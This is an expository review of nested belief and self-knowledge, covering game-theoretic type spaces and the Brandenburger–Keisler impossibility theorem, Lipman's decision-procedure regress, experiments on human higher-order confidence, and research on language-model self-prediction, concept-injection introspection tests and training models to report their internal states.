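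A finite table can represent every level of belief, but only for the types it lists. If Bob's actual beliefs match neither of his rows, Ann's model cannot represent them. Siniscalchi describes a "universal" type space that contains every hierarchy of probabilities in which each player's higher-order beliefs agree with the lower-order ones, each is certain that the other's do too, and so on. This space is infinite, since even the probability that Bob chooses left can take infinitely many values. A bounded agent could not list all the types in it and would have to choose a finite part.

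### Beliefs that every model leaves out

More memory allows a larger table, but some gaps remain even in infinite ones, as Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, proved. They start from a paradox about a player's "assumption", meaning a strongest belief that implies all the player's other beliefs. Suppose that

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

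In the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox, Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then in her view his assumption is right, so she doesn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't, then in her view his assumption is wrong, so she does. The paradox resembles the knower paradox, but here the self-reference passes through a second person, and neither player needs any beliefs about their own beliefs.

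The theorem concerns models of two players, Ann and Bob, who each have a set of states. In each state, a player considers some or all of the other's states possible. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true of every state of his that she considers possible. She assumes the statement if the states she considers possible are exactly those of which it is true. A model is complete for a language if, for each statement in the language that is true of at least one of a player's states, the other player has a state in which they assume it.

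If the language has a statement for every set of states, counting alone rules out a complete model. Suppose Ann has three states. They form seven non-empty sets, so Bob needs at least seven states, one for assuming each set. His seven states form 127 non-empty sets, so Ann needs at least 127 states, and so on. But most languages have far fewer statements than an infinite model has sets of states, so a model that is complete for everything the players can express seems possible.

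Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic ("all", "some", "and" and "not") and can describe which states each player considers possible. Such a language can express, for example, that Ann is in a state where she believes that Bob rules out that same state.

1. Suppose that in state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, he considers possible exactly those states of hers of which D is true.
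2. If D is true of x, then by line 1 Bob considers x possible in all those states. But by the definition of D he rules x out in all of them, which is a contradiction, since there is at least one.
3. If D is false of x, then in at least one of those states Bob considers x possible. By line 1, D is true of every state he considers possible there, so D is true of x, which is again a contradiction.

So there is no state in which Ann believes that Bob assumes D. If Bob assumes D in some state, Ann is missing a possible belief. If he never assumes D, but D is true of some state, Bob is missing one. Brandenburger and Keisler use simpler statements, such as "Bob rules out nothing", to cover the case where D is true of no state. They show that there is always a missing belief about one of six fairly short statements.

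The missing beliefs have only a few levels, so adding more levels would not supply them. One way to avoid the theorem is to require only that players can believe every possible statement, not that they can assume it. Another is to remove "not" from the language. Complete models then exist, but players can express only the opposite of D, not D itself. Probabilistic models such as the universal type space are complete in a different sense, because topological conditions restrict which beliefs count.

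A missing belief need not harm an agent that never needs it. The theorem is more troubling for game theory, where some arguments for standard solutions assume that the model is complete. One such solution is backward induction, in which players work out their moves starting from the end of the game.

### Deciding how to decide

Levels also increase in number when an agent reasons about its own reasoning. Economists often model a bounded agent as one that weighs the benefit of further thought against the resources it uses and chooses the best decision procedure. The objection is that an agent that can't work out the best action has no obvious way to work out the best procedure either, and using another procedure to choose between procedures raises the same difficulty.

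*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) gives an example along these lines. Ann can take $100 or a bet that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. If she thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not, each option is worth $100 on average. Testing the number first would raise the average to $150, so the test is worth up to $50 to her. But she may not know how much work the test will take. A book of algorithms might help, but she may not know whether it is worth buying.

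Lipman describes the regress as a sequence of growing sets. D₀ contains the available actions, and S₀ represents the agent's uncertainty about them. D₁ adds every procedure for investigating S₀ before acting. S₁ represents any uncertainty about those procedures, D₂ adds the procedures for investigating S₁, and so on. The regress ends if some set of options already includes every way of investigating the uncertainty about those options.

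All the finite levels together are generally not enough. A procedure might investigate something in S₀, then in S₁, then in S₂, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, because each level covers only the uncertainty below it. It first appears at the level after ω, where it adds new uncertainty.

Beliefs about other players' beliefs don't have this problem, because a probability distribution over the whole infinite hierarchy is fixed by its finite parts.

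Lipman proved that the regress of procedures also ends if one continues far enough through the ordinals. Suppose, for example, that the agent's language has countably many words and each computation investigates only finitely many levels. A procedure can then involve only countably many levels. Any countable series of ordinals below the first uncountable ordinal has a bound that is also below it, so every procedure available at that ordinal has already appeared at an earlier level. The restriction on computations is necessary because, if there were a computation for every set of states, there would always be more procedures than the states could describe.

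Lipman argues that at that point one can assume without contradiction that the agent chooses the option it perceives as best. The agent's perceptions may be badly mistaken, but they already account for every way it could improve them.

A bounded agent could fit this description but could not use it to decide how long to think. Lipman says explicitly that the modeller, not the agent, goes through the levels. The proof shows that a suitable set of options exists but gives no method for finding it, and the model takes the agent's perceptions as given instead of deriving them from the problem the agent faces. Comparing the perceived values of a huge set of options would also take work, which the model does not count separately from the choice. No procedure in the model can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

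The transfinite levels matter less for a real agent. Lipman notes that the ordinary infinite sequence is enough if every computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels, and the number of steps is limited. If the agent also has only 100 bits for describing a procedure, it can represent at most 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) procedures. The sequence then stops growing after finitely many levels, but the agent still can't compare that many procedures before it acts.

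In practice an agent can end the regress with a fixed rule, such as thinking for one second and then acting. It cannot check during that second whether one second is the right limit, but when it has more time it can compare different limits using the results of past decisions.

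## Experiments on self-knowledge in people and language models

An agent that learns from its past decisions needs some idea of which ones were good. Psychologists can measure how well people know this by giving them tasks with known answers and asking how sure they are of their responses. Recently they have added further questions, such as how sure people are that their confidence was appropriate. Researchers run related tests on language models, whose internal states they can record and change directly.

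An experiment of this kind can show that certain people or models have an ability at a certain order, but it can't rule out that some finite reasoner could go further, because a failure may come from the task, the sample or a lack of practice. It also has little bearing on the theorems about what a reasoner can prove about itself, because the people and models tested make fallible judgements about single answers.

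### Confidence about confidence

Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition*, showed 12 people two striped patches side by side for half a second and asked which had the wider stripes. All 12 had experience with such experiments, and three were authors of the paper. The researchers adjusted the difference in width to each person's eyesight, and people gave the right answer 78% of the time on average. Over 800 trials, each person also made three further kinds of judgement:

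- Second order: after each answer, whether they had high or low confidence that it was right.
- Third order: after every two trials, which of the two confidence ratings better reflected how they had done.
- Fourth order: whether they had high or low confidence in that choice.

The third-order question asks participants which of their confidence ratings was better, not which answer they were more confident about. Someone who was purely guessing and reported low confidence gave a good rating, while someone who hesitated between "high" and "low" may have given a poor one. Participants seem to have understood the distinction, since they preferred a low-confidence rating to a high one about a third of the time.

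The scores compare accuracy across these judgements. Suppose a person was right 90% of the time when confident and 60% when not on the trials whose ratings they chose, and 80% and 70% of the time on the other trials. The gap is 30 points for the chosen ratings and 10 for the rest, so the third-order choices carried some information. The fourth-order ratings carry information if this 20-point difference is larger when the person felt sure of the choice than when they felt unsure. Recht and colleagues used a standard measure of sensitivity instead of percentages, because going from 90% to 95% takes a much bigger improvement than going from 50% to 55%. As a group, the participants did better than chance at every order up to the fourth.

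How much better they could have done depends on how clearly they saw the stripes, so the researchers simulated an ideal observer that receives equally noisy evidence but adds no errors when it judges itself. Suppose it reports high confidence whenever the evidence favours one side by more than 1 unit. If the evidence favours one side by 0.1 on trial A and by 1.2 on trial B, it reports low confidence on A and high confidence on B. It then chooses A as the clearer case, because 0.1 is 0.9 below the threshold, while 1.2 is only 0.2 above it. The two margins differ by 0.7, and the observer compares this difference with another threshold to decide how confident to be in its choice.

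Most people came close to the ideal observer at the second order and fell further behind at the third and fourth. Recht and colleagues explain the decline by random error added each time a person re-evaluates the evidence. In their preferred model, some of this error alters the evidence and carries over to every later judgement, and some affects only the current response. The model can therefore account for people who did better at a higher order than at a lower one. Support for it is weak, however, because after a correction for chance it had a 38% probability of being the best of three candidates, against 33% for a model with one constant amount of error and 29% for a model in which all errors carry over.

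Some of the decline comes from the response format rather than the order. In a version that swapped the formats, ten returning participants chose between two trials at the second order and gave a high or low rating at the third. Error varied more with the format than with the order. Comparing two trials from memory is apparently harder than rating one, whatever the comparison is about.

Nobody has shown that people can't make fifth-order judgements, and this would be difficult to test. Even the ideal observer's fifth-order answers would contain so little information that distinguishing them from random ones as precisely as at the third order could take 8,000 trials. That would take about ten hours at the pace of the original experiment, and a real person's answers would contain additional errors. Recht and colleagues think that judgements beyond the fourth order are unlikely to be of practical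 use. On their account, the information in a half-second glimpse runs out. The experiment gives no reason to think that people have a fixed number of levels.

### Whether higher orders need a separate mechanism

Sherman and Seth (2024), in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, independently designed a similar experiment and analysed data from 30 people without special experience. Participants saw two groups of dots, decided which had more, and predicted their "exam grade" for the answer from A to D. After every two exams, they picked the one whose predicted grade better matched how they had really done. One way to score the match is

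1 − (c − a)²,

where c is the predicted grade on a scale from 0 to 1, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. People picked the exam with the better score in 68% of pairs, and in 60% of pairs even when they had predicted the same grade for both.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because participants were right about three-quarters of the time, so anyone who picked the exam with the higher predicted grade would also score well. Sherman and Seth therefore checked whether the grades separated right from wrong answers better on the exams people had picked. On one measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the grades on the picked exams scored 0.04 higher. The field's standard measure, which corrects for how well people do the basic task, showed no difference. The 0.04 difference also disappeared when the analysis covered only pairs in which both grades were B or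 C. People may therefore have just picked the exam to which they had given an A or a D.

Sherman and Seth reanalysed the data from the striped patches and found a difference of 0.05. When the two confidence ratings were the same, the difference shrank only to 0.04 but was no longer statistically significant. An effect of that size is hard to confirm with 12 people. The result for the middle grades is better evidence of a shortcut.

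The shortcut also resembles the ideal observer's strategy of choosing the trial whose evidence lies furthest from the threshold, since an A or a D is a rough record of that distance. So people can make third-order judgements, but these might just be second-order confidence on a finer scale.

Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023), in *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, tested this idea directly with 36 people online. Participants judged which of two squares had more dots, making 400 judgments in each of two conditions. In one condition, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the other, they reported high or low confidence and then whether they were certain of that report. The four pairs of answers correspond to the four ratings: 4 is high and certain, 3 is high and uncertain, 2 is low and uncertain, and 1 is low and certain.

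The two conditions gave almost identical results. Zheng and colleagues used a score that equals 1 when a person's confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as their accuracy allows. The score averaged 0.96 on trials where people were certain of their confidence report and 0.46 on the others. The four-point ratings, converted into pairs, gave 0.98 and 0.45. Accuracy and response times also matched, and the third-order judgements showed no sign of additional error. Zheng and colleagues conclude that one system probably makes both kinds of judgement.

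Participants may have just been using the two questions as a four-point scale. Those who answered the pairs of questions before seeing such a scale showed the same pattern, which counts against this. But the wording encouraged it. Participants who reported high confidence, for instance, were then asked whether they knew the answer for certain or just had a strong feeling, and Sherman and Seth note that this could be taken as a request for a finer rating. The questions also concerned one trial at a time, which may be why Zheng and colleagues found no extra error, while people who had to compare two trials did worse.

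If a single system does all this, the mind doesn't need a new part to add another order. The system can run the same process again on a stored quantity, much as a loop in a type table can generate beliefs of every order.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Nested beliefs about others are harder to score, because the answer to a question such as "Does Ann think that Bob wants Carol to believe it?" cannot be checked against a physical measurement. Researchers instead tell people a story in which the answer is clear and test whether they can follow it. When Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall did this in 1998, their participants did well up to the fourth order but made many errors at the fifth, although they could still remember chains of events of similar length. Later writers often treated this as the normal human limit.

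The format of the test seems to account for part of the difficulty people have in tracking nested mental states. In 2015 Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues presented stories either as acted scenes or as spoken descriptions, and found that people could follow at least seven levels of nesting in both, though the acted scenes appeared to be easier. A sentence with five nested verbs is hard to parse whatever it is about, so a purely verbal test partly measures how well people handle such sentences. Someone who watches Ann hide a letter from Bob can keep track of what each of them knows without putting it into words.

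Tests of confidence have also stopped short of the fifth order, but for a different reason. People following the stories have all the information they need but may lose track of it, while in the tests of confidence the information itself fades with each re-evaluation. Zheng and colleagues caution that their finding of a single system may hold only for perception, and that reasoning about other minds could involve partly separate systems.

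### Predicting one's own behaviour

A language model computes its next word from the text so far by passing lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Its training data contain many examples of people describing their own minds, so it can produce fluent statements about itself whether or not they are true. Researchers therefore test for privileged access, meaning access to information about the model that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs could not obtain. They also distinguish predicting what the model would do in some situation from reporting what is happening in its network now.

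In the best-known experiment on self-prediction, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues gave a model extra training in predicting its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. The paradox of the agent that does the opposite of its prediction doesn't arise here, because the model predicts in one conversation and acts in another, where it cannot see the prediction.

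A model need not monitor itself to predict its own behavior. A diner can predict what she would order at a restaurant by imagining the menu and seeing what appeals to her. Likewise, a model could begin to compute the answer it would give and read off the property it was asked to predict. This counts as privileged access because an outsider would need a copy of the model to do the same, but the model is using its ordinary abilities, not observing them.

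Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested how well language models predict their own behavior without special training. In one task, a model had to name a particular word, up to the tenth, in the answer it would give. It had to reply at once, so it could not write out the answer first and count the words. Across this and three other tasks, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

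The same paper illustrates how such an ability can arise from ordinary training. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond to 500 questions with particular words. Afterwards, it could often name the right word when asked what its first word would be, although it had never seen that question in training. The model may have been recalling the word associated with each of the 500 questions.

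In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to predict, without written reasoning, what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. But asking the model to predict a considered decision may simply lead it to give a more considered answer, as can happen when people ask themselves what they will think tomorrow.

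Most evidence against privileged access comes from models without special training. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical. They compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences, which directly reflect what a model has learned about the language. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

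*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Earlier work had found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly judge whether its temperature was high or low. In the new tests, models did no better than chance, and no better than another model that read the same text. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain that the models judged temperature by the style of the sentence. Models usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence on request and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting.

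These findings are compatible with Binder's. A model that can compute what it would answer has a way to predict its answers, but this does not help it find out its temperature, which is applied only after the network has computed its output. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* accepts that larger models with extra training may have privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

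### Detecting a planted concept

To test whether a model can report its present state, a researcher has to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this by putting a known concept into the network. Lindsey recorded the activations of several versions of Anthropic's model Claude when asked to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents dust. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

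A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before using the word for it, named the right concept and stayed coherent. The order matters because a model that has already begun to write about dust, for example, can infer the injection from its own text. With the injection at the most effective strength and about two-thirds of the way through the layers, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials. The standard versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though at 95% confidence this is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

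Lindsey checked some simpler explanations. One was that an injection makes the model say "yes" to everything, but injections did not increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Another was that the model claims a detection only because this lets it talk about dust. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

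Success depended heavily on the set-up. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Models not yet trained as assistants claimed to detect a concept no more often when one had been injected than when none had. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied detecting it but still mentioned the ocean: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

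In a further experiment, which did not ask the model about injections, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word, the model tended to accept it as intended. Its answer must have depended on those earlier activations, because the visible text was the same in both cases. This effect was strongest at a different layer from the detection of injected thoughts, so the two probably use different mechanisms.

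Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and does not claim that the models are conscious. Anthropic has released more capable models since Opus 4.1, and their success rate may well differ.

### What the reports depend on

Only Anthropic can change Claude's activations, so others have repeated the experiment on models whose networks are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts:

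| Model | Reports an injection (best layer) | Names the right concept (best layer) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |

The percentages leave out garbled or off-topic replies, which are common when the injection is strong.

The models reported an injection much more often than they could identify the injected concept, and their wrong guesses had little to do with it. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and name the right concept mainly because the injection makes them more likely to say it. They compare this with a classic account of human introspection by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

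Their controls weaken even the claim about detection. At one setting, an injection led Qwen to agree 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections into another model as readily as injections into itself. At a few layers, however, it reported injections into itself more often than it agreed with any of the control statements, and that difference still needs explaining.

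*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether a model that correctly detects an injection knows that its activations were altered. In Lindsey's design, something is unusual only on the trials with altered activations, so a model could answer correctly just by noticing that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these trials as injections too. When the models could also report a manipulated prompt, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

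So these models cannot tell where an anomaly comes from. They may still have access to their states, since a strange prompt changes the activations too, and Singh and colleagues grant that a genuine monitor might detect a state without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues also think models could probably learn to tell the two cases apart.

Their deeper objection is that success would not establish introspection either. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number in the network gets too large. It would have privileged access and might never be wrong, but it would not represent the network's state as a state of the network. Singh and colleagues reserve "introspection" for systems that do, and argue that researchers can establish this only by also examining how the network produces the report. The dispute between Zheng's group and its critics was similar,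 because researchers could not tell from the answers alone whether a higher-order judgement had its own mechanism.

Other tests fail at an earlier stage. In one, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations and ask the model to predict the group for new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that used only the words, and no activations from later layers, did as well as the model. When they made the grouping arbitrary, so that the sentences' meaning no longer helped, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common group.

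A model might also be able to control its activations, which would require some access to them. Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and the pattern for that word did become stronger, but the prompt contained the word. Aoki and colleagues removed this cue. Their models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns, received a score after each turn, and were told only to make the score as high as possible. The score measured, for example, how positive the sentence appeared in the model's activations, but the text did not reveal this. In the main test of sentiment, the activations became more positive over time in all four models, whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Some comparisons showed small effects in the right direction, but these were not consistent across models and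 types of sentence.

### Training models to report on themselves

If untrained self-reports are unreliable, perhaps training can improve them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 invented characters, and later had it describe the preferences it had learned. One character, for example, chooses washing machines by giving fixed weights to noise, price and three other features. The weights were random, so the model could not guess them from common sense, and the training examples showed only the choices.

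The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those behind its choices. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained to report the weights. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices.

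Atkinson and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. During training, the information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier. They suspect that the layers that put things into words can use this information only if it is available early enough. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model gave much better reports when they restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

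They also compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the overlap was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. In principle, one could use the overlap to pick out trustworthy reports without checking their claims. But all the accurate models started from the late stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the early stage, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between the two stages.

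A learned preference is a stable disposition. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report a momentary state instead, such as the activation of a single neuron as the model reads a given word. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was reading, the reports hardly reflected the new value, except for neurons in early layers at words close to the question. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals, much as a person might estimate their pulse from how many stairs they had just climbed.

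To correct this, Tang and colleagues overwrote the neuron with random values during training and rewarded the model for reporting those values. The reports then followed the real value much more closely. They also stayed more accurate on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text, where the old clues were less reliable. States in the late layers remained difficult to report. In these networks, processing a later word can use an earlier word's activations only in the layers above them, so a value that appears near the top has few layers left in which to affect the report.

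The skill carried over to new positions in a text but not to neurons or layers left out of training. With a fixed amount of data, a model could learn to report on about ten neurons, and reporting on more required more data. The main model in these experiments, Llama 3.2 1B, is small by current standards but has about 131,000 neurons.
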